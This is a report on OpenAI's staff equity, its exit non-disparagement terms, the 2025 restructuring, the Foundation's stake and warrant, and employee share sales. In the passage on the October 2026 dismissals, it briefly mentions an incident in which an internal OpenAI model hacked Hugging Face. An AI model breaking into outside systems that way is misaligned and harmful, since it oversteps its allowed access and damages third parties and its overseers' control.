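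OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign quickly. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven days, although the founding documents allowed 60. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that failing to sign "could impact your equity". Most departing employees gave in and signed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign when he resigned in 2024. *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* puts the equity at risk at about $2 million. Kokotajlo estimated that it was about 85 percent of what his family would otherwise have owned, and said he wanted to keep his right to criticise the company. In May of that year he confirmed that he had kept his vested units. But he expected to lose them when he refused, so his refusal is much stronger evidence about his motives than anything he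 could have said without risking money.

Altman apologised the day after the first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published the founding papers, dated 10 April 2023, with his signature on them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the clause dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But he had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day rule in plain language. Someone at OpenAI was telling leavers about the threat to their equity that spring, though both men may have signed long legal documents without reading them.

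OpenAI changed its terms within five days of the first article. Some people doubted that the change reached all former staff. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* says that the old terms had silenced hundreds of people and that few had publicly confirmed their release. In June, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a letter warning of the dangers of advanced AI (Burga 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers*). The signatories demanded, among other things, that companies stop using vested pay to punish people who criticise them over risks.

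The agreements gave departing staff a financial reason to keep quiet. It is harder to know how much criticism they prevented, because some signers may have had nothing critical to say, and others may have kept quiet anyway to avoid a lawsuit or stay on good terms with friends still at the company.

### Speed and silence, or loyalty and leverage

Critics of large staff stakes argue that such stakes encourage employees to move fast and keep quiet about problems. An employee's units gain value if OpenAI releases a profitable model early. If that model does serious harm to outsiders, the units can fall to zero but no further, and the people harmed bear the rest of the loss. Staff who might raise an alarm also know that a delay or a scandal could postpone their next chance to sell. Because a private company decides when they can sell, they depend on its goodwill for years, including after they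 leave.

Under the old exit terms, OpenAI's control over the units gave an ordinary employee a far stronger reason for silence than the effect of speaking out on their price. When OpenAI was worth $86 billion, an employee with $2 million of units held 0.0023 percent of the company. If this person's warning delayed a product and cut OpenAI's value by 1 percent, or $860 million, the employee would lose $20,000. Refusing to sign put the whole $2 million at risk, a hundred times as much. The effect on price matters more to a founder with 2 percent, who would lose $17.2 million from the same fall, 860 times as much as the employee.

 

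The November 2023 dispute was unusual because OpenAI's whole valuation seemed to be at risk. Employees could lose nearly all the value of their shares, and they could prevent this only by acting together.

Defenders of staff ownership point out that shares reward patience when they vest over four years and can't be sold quickly. Staff who hold them lose money if the company cuts corners and later faces lawsuits, a ban or public anger. Equity also keeps experienced people, including safety researchers, who might otherwise leave for richer rivals, as OpenAI's early staff did when it had no stock to offer. It gives staff a common interest, so they can act together against managers or investors. Staff who have already sold a few million dollars of shares can also afford to resign on principle.

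This argument depends on how soon staff can sell. In November 2023 some were weeks away from a sale, and OpenAI's value ten years later hardly mattered for the units they meant to sell. The argument also covers only harms that eventually cost the company money.

Staff had leverage in 2023 mainly because OpenAI couldn't replace their skills and Microsoft had offered them jobs. They used it to defeat the board, the only body with a legal duty to put the mission first. Thrive, an investor, also wanted Altman back, so staff weren't opposing investors. The 2024 change to the exit terms is a better example of staff pressure on managers, since Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside the company, but everyone with vested units stood to gain personally from that change.

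### Evidence from other companies

Research on ordinary companies gives each side some support. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies granted ordinary staff more stock options while misreporting their accounts. Of these companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face a whistleblower. This fits the idea that equity discourages staff from reporting misconduct, though the companies that granted more options may also have had happier staff.

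Money can encourage people to speak as well. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where the law often lets whistleblowers claim part of the money the government recovers, compared with 14 percent in industries without such rewards. But in 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported losing their job, quitting under pressure or having their duties changed. An AI researcher who warns that a future model might be dangerous could face the same consequences with no prospect of a reward, because such a danger, unlike fraud, usually has no clear legal definition and no victim who can recover money.

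*Swinging for the Fences* (Sanders and Hambrick, 2007) found that chief executives with many options made bigger bets, which produced more large losses than large gains. *Non-Executive Employee Stock Options and Corporate Innovation* (Chang, Fu, Low and colleagues, 2015) found that options for ordinary staff were associated with more innovation, mainly because they encouraged risk-taking. That helps a company making software, but it is less clearly good when a failed experiment could hurt people outside the company. Options encourage risk more than shares do, because an option that is already worthless can't lose any more value, while a share keeps falling with the company. These results therefore apply only loosely to PPUs and restricted stock units.

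*Incentives, Targeting, and Firm Performance* (Hochberg and Lindsey, 2010) offers the best support for the defenders. Companies that gave options broadly to their staff performed better, especially smaller companies, and the pattern suggested that co-workers cooperated and monitored each other. Such monitoring might also help explain why some OpenAI employees felt pressure to sign the letter.

### What AI staff did in 2025 and 2026

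Former OpenAI staff became more outspoken after the exit terms changed. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 twelve of them asked a federal court to hear their views in Musk's lawsuit against the company. One, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to employees about what he knew of the exit agreements. Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason for some caution about his claim. Fortune also reported that former staff signed an open letter that month against OpenAI's plan to become a more ordinary for-profit company. Any of them who still held units were opposing a plan that would probably have made those units more valuable.

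Current staff have also spoken up, mostly in groups. In February 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google signed a petition against the use of their companies' AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that kill without human oversight (Lee, 2026). Internal messages that Lovely (2026) obtained for *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* show that staff pressure influenced Brockman too. Staff with valuable stakes were willing to argue with their managers, at least when many colleagues joined them.

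*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest of these efforts, asks the American government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. By July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed it. A slowdown could reduce the value of their shares, so the signatures are evidence against a simple theory that equity makes people favour speed. That evidence is weak, however, because signing did not mean defying an employer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement too (Fortune, 2026), and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording (Axios, 2026). The statement also asks for the option of slowing the whole industry, which would harm each company less than slowing down alone.

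In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had helped investigate an incident in which an internal OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI accused the three of a "significant breach of trust" and said it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny wrongdoing in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* and say that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Twenty Democrats in Congress later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026).

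The researchers' letter doesn't mention equity, and outsiders can't measure how frightened their colleagues are. But dismissal still carries a financial risk after the end of the old exit agreements, because OpenAI's 2024 promise protects only vested equity. Someone dismissed one year into a four-year grant of $2 million would normally lose the unvested $1.5 million.

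## How OpenAI's nonprofit came to hold 26 percent, 2024 to 2025

In 2024 OpenAI decided to replace its capped-profit business, a limited liability company, with one that could sell ordinary shares. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI risked losing a $20 billion investment from SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, if it did not finish the change by the end of 2025.

The nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business and had a claim on all profits above the caps on investors' and employees' returns. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, says, based on 2023 reporting, that the nonprofit also had an ordinary stake of about 2 percent. A charity can't give its property away to private investors, so OpenAI had to work out how many shares these rights were worth.

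### Pricing the nonprofit's rights

The value of the nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps depended on how likely OpenAI was to make extremely large profits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI will pay out either $200 billion or $5 trillion in total, and that the caps let investors and staff keep the first $500 billion. The nonprofit would get nothing if the total is $200 billion and $4.5 trillion if it is $5 trillion.

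| Chance of the $5 trillion outcome | Average payout to everyone | Average payout to the nonprofit | Nonprofit's fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $248 billion | $45 billion | 18% |
| 2% | $296 billion | $90 billion | 30% |
| 5% | $440 billion | $225 billion | 51% |
| 10% | $680 billion | $450 billion | 66% |

Nobody can reliably tell a 1 percent chance from a 5 percent chance in a case like this, yet a 5 percent chance would entitle the nonprofit to half the company and a 1 percent chance to less than a fifth. This was awkward for OpenAI's managers, because the more confident they were of building AGI, the more shares they owed the nonprofit.

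The nonprofit's control was even harder to price. Buyers usually pay extra for enough votes to choose a company's managers, and that premium is a rough guide. But the nonprofit could also use its control to hold back a profitable but dangerous model, and no buyer would pay for that power because the benefit goes to the public. OpenAI could avoid pricing control by leaving it with the nonprofit, but that wasn't its initial plan.

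### The 2024 plan and Musk's bid

Under the first plan, the nonprofit would have stopped overseeing the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). It would instead have become a shareholder in a public benefit corporation. In December 2024 OpenAI said that independent financial advisers would set a fair value for the nonprofit's shares, but gave no figure. Not For Private Gain uses a rumoured value of $30 billion, which it puts at roughly 9 to 19 percent of OpenAI's valuation.

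In February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of the business. OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer within days.

Musk's bid still made it harder for a charity's directors to justify selling for $30 billion what he had offered to buy for more than three times as much. The percentages in Not For Private Gain imply that OpenAI was worth between $160 billion and $330 billion, which would make his offer equal to between 30 and 60 percent of the company's value.

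The bid is flawed evidence of a fair price, though. Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and was suing to stop the restructuring, so he gained from making it more expensive even if he never bought anything. His lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI halted the conversion. He was also bidding for control, which the nonprofit kept.

It is hard to tell how much the bid raised the final price. The nonprofit ended up with a higher percentage than rumoured, but most of the increase in the stake's dollar value since the bid came from OpenAI's rising valuation. When OpenAI raised money at a $300 billion valuation in March 2025, 26 percent would have been worth $78 billion, less than Musk had offered. By October investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion, making 26 percent worth $130 billion.

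### The reversal and its conditions

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice, led by Attorney General Kathy Jennings, says this followed "engagement and prompting" by her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The department was crediting itself, but both officials had real power over the deal. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

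The reversal simplified the pricing, because the nonprofit no longer needed compensation for giving up control. In September, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion, at least 20 percent of a $500 billion company. The nonprofit would therefore keep control and also get a larger stake than the $30 billion it would reportedly have received for giving up control. Either that rumoured figure was wrong or the first plan would have paid the charity far too little.

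Both attorneys general agreed in late October not to object, on conditions. The California Attorney General (2025) set them out in a memorandum that OpenAI signed, and Delaware published a similar list. The main ones leave some gaps:

| Condition | Possible weakness |
|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | This lasts only while the Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N, which its board may choose to give up |
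| The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or to sell itself | The Foundation's directors are mostly the company's directors too |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests | Somebody still has to decide which questions count as safety questions |
| The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk limits | Only the committee's chair has to stay off the company's board |
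| California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission or a loss of its right to appoint directors | Notice is not a veto |

The Foundation's control comes from the Class N stock, not from its 26 percent stake, so it could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. The memorandum gives it the "sole" power to appoint directors but doesn't use that word about removing them. It also mentions a Class B stock in a clause about shares that vote on directors, so other shareholders may have some say in removing a director, though the memorandum doesn't explain how.

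A bigger doubt is whether the Foundation would ever use its power. When the deal closed, the Foundation had eight directors, and seven of them, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as an observer. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. If the Foundation wanted to replace the company's directors, most of its own directors would have to remove themselves from the company's board.

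OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try to assert itself by dismissing Altman in 2023, but it failed despite its formal power, which supports Weissman's conclusion for a different reason.

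### The split on 28 October 2025

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the percentages below, and the dollar values are based on a valuation of about $500 billion.

| Holder | Economic stake | Approximate value | Directors it appoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | All |
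| Microsoft | roughly 27% | $135 billion | None |
| Current and former staff, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion | None |

These figures leave out the warrant the Foundation received. OpenAI published a single combined figure for staff and other investors, so the table can't show how much of the company its employees owned.

OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that Microsoft's 27 percent was on an "as-converted diluted basis", which is similar to a fully diluted count. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, Microsoft would have held 32.5 percent. Those rounds therefore cut Microsoft's percentage by about a sixth and left the new investors with about 17 percent of the company. The same dilution would have reduced an employee's 0.1 percent stake to about 0.083 percent.

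This calculation assumes that Microsoft counted shares the same way both times. The statement uses the word "diluted" only for the 27 percent, so part of the gap may come from a difference in counting. The one-sixth cut also doesn't apply to the Foundation, which had few if any ordinary shares to dilute before October 2025. Its 26 percent was negotiated with the recent rounds already taken into account.

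Microsoft did well despite its smaller percentage. By March 2026 it had paid in $11.8 billion of the $13 billion it had promised, according to the blog Bubbles, so its $135 billion stake was worth more than eleven times that amount. Microsoft also recorded a "dilution gain" on the restructuring. Its accounts had carried the stake at far less than new investors were paying, so a smaller share of a company with much more cash had a higher book value.

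Besides its shares, Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on supplying OpenAI's computing power. The stakes of 27 percent for Microsoft and 26 percent for the Foundation therefore don't reflect these commercial terms or the Foundation's control of the board.

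### The warrant

The Foundation's warrant partly replaces its old claim on extraordinary profits. It pays out only if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. A tenfold rise over that period requires average growth of about 16.6 percent a year. The further the price is above that level when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation gets. As OpenAI describes it, only the final price matters, so the Foundation would get no extra shares if the price rose twelvefold by 2035 but fell to nine times its starting level by 2040.

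OpenAI has not published the number of shares the warrant covers. To illustrate with invented share numbers, suppose OpenAI has 1 billion shares at $500 each, of which the Foundation owns 260 million. Suppose also that the warrant lets the Foundation buy 100 million more at $5,000 each, and that it gives up some of those shares instead of paying cash. The number of shares it would receive is 100 million × (share price − $5,000) ÷ share price. This example assumes that OpenAI issues no other shares for 15 years.

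| Share price in 2040 | Multiple of the 2025 price | Extra shares for the Foundation | Foundation's percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,500 | 9 | none | 26.0% |
| $6,000 | 12 | 16.7 million | 27.2% |
| $10,000 | 20 | 50 million | 29.5% |
| $20,000 | 40 | 75 million | 31.2% |

The Foundation's stake depends heavily on the missing share count. If the warrant covered 500 million shares instead of 100 million, the Foundation would own 40.8 percent at a price of $10,000. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, complains that investors can't model their dilution without the share count.

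A tax return that became public in December 2026 gives some idea of the warrant's value. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reports that on 31 December 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion of equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. Those rights are almost certainly the warrant. A Chinese report on the same return, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), describes the holdings as equity and warrants. If $140.2 billion was still 26 percent of the company, the warrant was worth another 5 percent. But the $26.8 billion is an accounting estimate that outsiders can't check without the share count, and the warrant may pay nothing.

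### Did the charity get a fair price?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit was not fairly compensated. He says it held most of the rights to OpenAI's future profits before the restructuring and exchanged them for about a quarter of the shares. He also expected it to lose much of its practical control. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports his estimate that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than 50 percent. At a $500 billion valuation, that stake would be worth at least $250 billion, which is at least $120 billion more than the nonprofit received. Even counting the warrant at its value on the tax return, the nonprofit had only about 31 percent.

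OpenAI replies that the nonprofit's board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. It also points to the warrant and says that the Foundation is positioned to be the "single largest long-term beneficiary" of its success. Microsoft's stake was slightly larger at closing, so that claim depends on future events. Taylor (2025) adds in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

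Taylor's point about timing is a serious one, because a charity that wants to prepare the world for AGI may reasonably prefer money it can spend beforehand. In the invented example with the two payouts, the nonprofit's old claim would have given it nothing if OpenAI paid out $200 billion, while 26 percent gives it $52 billion. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4.5 trillion under the old terms and gets $1.3 trillion from its 26 percent, before any shares from the warrant. The nonprofit gave up most of an enormous but unlikely payout in exchange for a large sum it is much more likely to receive.

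But this doesn't show that the exchange rate was fair. That depends partly on how likely OpenAI is to pay out trillions. A 5 percent chance would support Mowshowitz's view, while something nearer 1 percent would support OpenAI's. If the old profit caps were going to rise by 20 percent a year, as the press reported in 2023, the nonprofit's claim was worth less than critics assume.

The official reviews offer limited evidence that the deal was fair to the nonprofit. California's memorandum refers to the deal as "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, but the state relied on information from OpenAI and reserved its rights if that information proved incomplete. Delaware's review is more reassuring because the state hired its own financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis, but the state's announcement gives no valuation. The board's unanimity is less persuasive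 because nearly all its members were also going to run the company on the other side of the deal. The most useful evidence would be the advisers' estimate of what the profit claim was worth and the odds they assumed, but OpenAI hasn't published either.

### The Foundation's percentage after the 2026 round

The Foundation's 26 percent soon began to shrink. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published in February, announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion, not counting the new money. The completed round totaled $122 billion, valuing OpenAI at $852 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Amazon had agreed to invest $50 billion of the total, but $35 billion of its investment depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.

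If the Foundation still held 26 percent just before the round and bought no new shares, its percentage fell as follows:

| Stage | Company valuation | Foundation's percentage | Value of its shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $500 billion | 26% | $130 billion |
| Just before the 2026 round | $730 billion | 26% | $190 billion |
| After the round, without Amazon's conditional $35 billion | $817 billion | 23.2% | $190 billion |
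| After the whole round | $852 billion | 22.3% | $190 billion |

OpenAI valued the stake at "over $180 billion" in February. If the true figure was close to $180 billion, the Foundation's share had already fallen to about 24.7 percent before the round, perhaps because OpenAI had issued shares to staff. The whole round would then reduce it to 21.1 percent. The Foundation will therefore likely hold about 21 to 22 percent once all the money arrives. OpenAI has not confirmed any percentage in this range.

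Two other figures from the spring of 2026 are compatible with a stake of about 22 percent but too imprecise to confirm it. In Musk's lawsuit, Brockman testified that the nonprofit had "over $150 billion worth of equity value", according to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake*. OpenAI's lawyer told the same jury that the Foundation had roughly $200 billion in assets, KTVU reported.

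An ownership table that circulated online in April put the Foundation's stake at 25.8 percent. Parameter, which covered the table, thought it had been compiled from public information. It valued Microsoft's stake at about $228 billion, or 26.8 percent of $852 billion, so its compiler seems to have carried over the October percentages almost unchanged. askhoma's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* puts the Foundation's stake at 27 percent, which may be Microsoft's share reported by mistake.

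Microsoft still reported a stake of about 27 percent for the quarter ending 31 March 2026, according to Bubbles. The new shares should have diluted Microsoft and the Foundation by the same proportion, which would put Microsoft at about 23 percent after the whole round. The round finished at the very end of that quarter, so Microsoft's figure probably left out most of the new shares.

The round didn't make the Foundation poorer, but the Foundation will receive a smaller part of any later rise in OpenAI's value unless the warrant pays out. Its power to appoint the board is unchanged because that comes from the Class N stock. The Foundation's shares went from $130 billion to more than $180 billion, so the price of each share must have risen by at least 38 percent. That brings the warrant a little closer to paying out, but the share price must still rise roughly sevenfold by 2040.

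## What OpenAI's staff and leaders hold: share sales and court testimony, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI reports that in October 2025, "current and former employees and investors" other than the Foundation and Microsoft together held 47 percent of its shares. This figure includes SoftBank's stake, and no official document seems to separate the staff's shares from the investors'. Outsiders rely on leaks about the staff's total, reports on share sales, and testimony in Musk's lawsuit.

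The restructuring also converted staff's profit participation units into ordinary stock of the same type that investors hold, with no cap on its value.

### Where the 26 percent for employees comes from

News articles often say that employees own 26 percent of OpenAI. The number seems to come from The Information, a technology news site, which published a chart of the new company's owners before Microsoft and the two attorneys general had approved the restructuring. Lyubimova, writing for the website Aigazine, repeated a breakdown shared by Amir Efrati, an editor at The Information. It gave 26 percent to employees, 15 percent to investors from 2025, 4 percent to investors from 2024, and 1 percent to early backers. These add up to 46 percent, which fits OpenAI's figure of 47 percent if the difference is rounding. But Lyubimova's article is a weak source, because it says that investors' returns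 were still capped when the restructuring had just removed the caps.

In January 2026 The Information reported that the 26 percent consisted of $80 billion in vested equity that OpenAI had already given staff and a pool for staff awards, set aside in the autumn of 2025, equal to 10 percent of the company. The report cited two people with knowledge of the plans, and Reuters could not verify it (*OpenAI earmarks $50 billion for employee stock grant pool, The Information reports*, Reuters, 2026). At the October valuation of $500 billion, the vested equity comes to 16 percent, which brings the total with the pool to 26 percent.

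| Part of the 47 percent, October 2025 | Percentage of OpenAI | Value at $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Staff equity that had vested | 16% | $80 billion |
| Pool set aside for staff awards | 10% | $50 billion |
| Investors from 2025 | 15% | $75 billion |
| Investors from 2024 | 4% | $20 billion |
| Early backers | 1% | $5 billion |

More than a third of the 26 percent was stock that OpenAI had reserved, some of it presumably for people it had not yet hired, so employees owned less than 26 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly sets aside $50 billion for employee stock program* missed this distinction and reported that employees "now own about 26 percent". Storyboard18's *OpenAI sets aside 10% equity pool for employees as valuation talks accelerate* (2026) used the more careful phrase "employee-related equity", but mistook the company's $500 billion value for that of the pool.

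The pool is probably part of OpenAI's 47 percent. Otherwise, investors would have held the remaining 31 percent, more than the 20 percent in Efrati's breakdown.

The 16 percent figure is a better estimate of what staff owned, but it is still uncertain. If the $80 billion includes every unit that ever vested, it counts some that staff had already sold to investors. It is also unclear whether the pool includes awards that employees had received but not yet earned. The breakdown and the January report both come from The Information, so they are not independent confirmation of each other.

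The 2026 funding round diluted existing shareholders. If OpenAI issued no other shares, the full $122 billion round would have cut the staff's stake from 16 percent to 13.7 percent and the pool's from 10 percent to 8.6 percent. At the new valuation of $852 billion, the staff's stake would have been worth about $117 billion, $37 billion more than in October.

### Selling shares before a listing

In late 2024 SoftBank made a tender offer for $1.5 billion of OpenAI stock held by current and former employees. Fortune (2024) reported that each person could sell up to $10 million. Every eligible current employee could sell the full amount, but former employees might have to sell less if people offered more stock than SoftBank was buying.

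OpenAI said in May 2024 that it expected former staff to keep getting the same price for their shares as current staff, but that was little help to anyone who couldn't sell as many as they wanted.

The next sale, in October 2025, was more than four times as large. Staff and former staff sold $6.6 billion of stock at a $500 billion valuation, according to Sharecast News (2025). OpenAI had first planned for about $6 billion and then raised the maximum to $10.3 billion. The buyers included SoftBank, Thrive Capital, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX and the American investment firms Dragoneer and T. Rowe Price. Sellers had to have held their shares for more than two years, according to Particle's *OpenAI Upsizes Employee Share Sale to $10.3 Billion at $500 Billion Valuation*.

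Details about the sellers emerged only in May 2026, in a Wall Street Journal report described in Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026). More than 600 people sold shares, and about 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each. OpenAI had raised that limit from $10 million because outside investors wanted more stock, according to Particle's *OpenAI Employees Reaped $6.6 Billion in Pre-IPO Stock Sale*.

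The cash was spread unevenly. The 75 people who sold up to the limit received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total. The other sellers, if there were about 525 of them, averaged roughly $8.3 million. OpenAI had about 4,000 employees at the time, so at least about 85 percent of the staff sold nothing, and more if some of the 600 sellers had already left. Many of those who didn't sell were probably too new to qualify.

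Staff left more than a third of the $10.3 billion unsold. Newsio (2025) cites a person briefed on internal discussions as saying OpenAI saw this as a vote of confidence in its future. That may be partly right, and the shares staff kept had risen by around 40 percent by the following spring. But OpenAI's rules also limited sales. The 75 people who sold the maximum may have wanted to sell more, and recent recruits couldn't sell at all. The $6.6 billion sold was only about 8 percent of the vested equity reported in January, so staff as a group remained heavily exposed to OpenAI's share price.

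In August 2026 OpenAI completed another sale of about $7 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*, citing Bloomberg, says that OpenAI bought the shares itself instead of bringing in outside investors. Current and former employees could take part. CTech does not mention a limit per person.

Unlike a sale to SoftBank, this purchase could raise the other owners' percentages slightly, because OpenAI can cancel the shares it buys. The August purchase covered about 0.8 percent of the company, so cancelling those shares would lift a 22 percent stake to roughly 22.2 percent. The remaining owners would bear the cost indirectly, since OpenAI would have $7 billion less to spend on computers and research. If OpenAI put the shares back into the staff pool instead, the other owners' fully diluted percentages would not rise.

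### Stock awards and the competition for staff

OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis reported by Fortune (2026). Across roughly 4,000 employees, that comes to $6 billion. The Journal compared OpenAI's average with that of 18 other large technology companies in the year before each went public, adjusting for inflation. OpenAI's was about 34 times theirs, according to Infinity Compliance's repost of the Journal's article, *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*. The average at the other companies was therefore about $44,000.

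A few enormous awards can make an average misleading. If 100 star researchers had received $20 million each, for example, they would account for $2 billion of the $6 billion, and everyone else would average about $1 million. That would still be extraordinary pay, but well below the headline average.

Competition from Meta explains much of this generosity. In 2025 Meta was offering some researchers packages worth more than $100 million, and Fortune (2025) noted that the October share sale could help OpenAI persuade staff to turn down such offers. Meta reportedly hired more than 20 people from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT. In August 2025 OpenAI gave one-time bonuses to selected researchers and engineers.

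OpenAI also removed a six-month wait before new employees' equity began to vest, according to Particle. Under the old rule, someone with a $2 million award vesting monthly over four years would have kept nothing if they left after five months. Now they would keep about $208,000. The change makes joining OpenAI less risky, but employees also give up less money if they leave early, so it probably helps more with recruiting than with keeping people.

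The two-year rule for selling shares also does less to keep staff than it seems. It makes them wait for cash, but former employees could also take part in the 2025 sale, so people did not have to stay at OpenAI to qualify. Unvested stock gives employees a stronger reason to stay.

The Journal wrote that the awards were diluting existing shareholders "at a rapid clip". At a $500 billion valuation, $6 billion of new stock is 1.2 percent of the company. That is substantial dilution for one year, but the 2026 funding round gave new investors about 14 percent at once. The awards have a larger effect on OpenAI's accounts, since the company expected stock pay to equal 46 percent of its 2025 revenue.

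OpenAI told investors it expected this cost to grow by about $3 billion a year through 2030. At that rate, it would rise from $6 billion to $21 billion in 2030 and total $75 billion over the five years from 2026. The pool OpenAI set aside in autumn 2025 was worth about $73 billion at the share price of the 2026 round, so it looks large enough for roughly five years of awards. The comparison is loose because part of the future cost comes from awards staff already hold. A higher share price would also let OpenAI grant the same dollar amounts with fewer shares.

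### Brockman's stake and his other interests

The best evidence about individual holdings comes from the trial of Musk's lawsuit, which began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. On 4 May Brockman agreed under oath that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and said he had put none of his own money into the company, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026).

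At the $852 billion valuation, $30 billion is about 3.5 percent of OpenAI. The exact percentage depends on which shares the valuation includes and on what Brockman meant. Quartz reports that he first accepted a figure above $20 billion and then said it was "closer to $30 billion", which could mean anything over $25 billion.

| Value of the stake | Valuation of OpenAI | Brockman's percentage |
|---|---|---|
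| $30 billion | $852 billion | 3.5% |
| $30 billion | $817 billion, without Amazon's conditional $35 billion | 3.7% |
| $25 billion | $852 billion | 2.9% |

All three rows are based on the assumption that Brockman used the share price from the spring 2026 round. He probably did, because OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake at about $200 billion on the same day, far above the $130 billion it was worth at the October price. A second assumption is that he owns fully vested shares, not options.

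Nvidia, the chip maker, invested $30 billion in the same round, Bloomberg reported, so it paid cash for a stake about the size of Brockman's. Like Brockman, founders of ordinary startups often receive most of their shares for work, but his case is unusual because he began that work at a charity with no shares to give.

Brockman's financial ties to Altman also came out in court. In 2017 Altman gave him a share of the Altman family office, a private firm that manages Altman's wealth. The share was worth $10 million at the time, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). Musk's adviser Jared Birchall heard about the gift from Altman that year and warned Musk that Brockman might have "a greater allegiance to Sam" because of it. Musk forwarded the message to Brockman with two question marks. Asked in court whether he was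 loyal to Altman, Brockman replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

This gift matters more for its timing than its size. Brockman, Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever were negotiating that year over who would control a for-profit OpenAI when one of them gave another a valuable asset. But Musk learned of the gift at the time, which weakens any suggestion that Altman hid it from him.

Brockman also disclosed shares in two companies that Altman had backed, Cerebras and Helion Energy. Brockman owned shares in Cerebras, which makes AI chips, at various times when OpenAI was discussing buying the company. In 2026 OpenAI said it would spend a significant amount on Cerebras chips. Helion is trying to generate power from nuclear fusion. Altman has invested hundreds of millions of dollars in Helion and left its board in March 2026 because Helion and OpenAI were looking to work together.

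Such interests can conflict with an executive's stake in OpenAI. If OpenAI paid a supplier $1 billion more than its products were worth, Brockman would lose about $35 million through his 3.5 percent of OpenAI. He would gain overall only if he owned more than 3.5 percent of the supplier. His large OpenAI stake therefore reduces his incentive to overpay. An executive with shares in the supplier and none in OpenAI would gain from any overpayment. This calculation covers only incentives and doesn't show that OpenAI overpaid either company.

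### Sutskever and the other large holders

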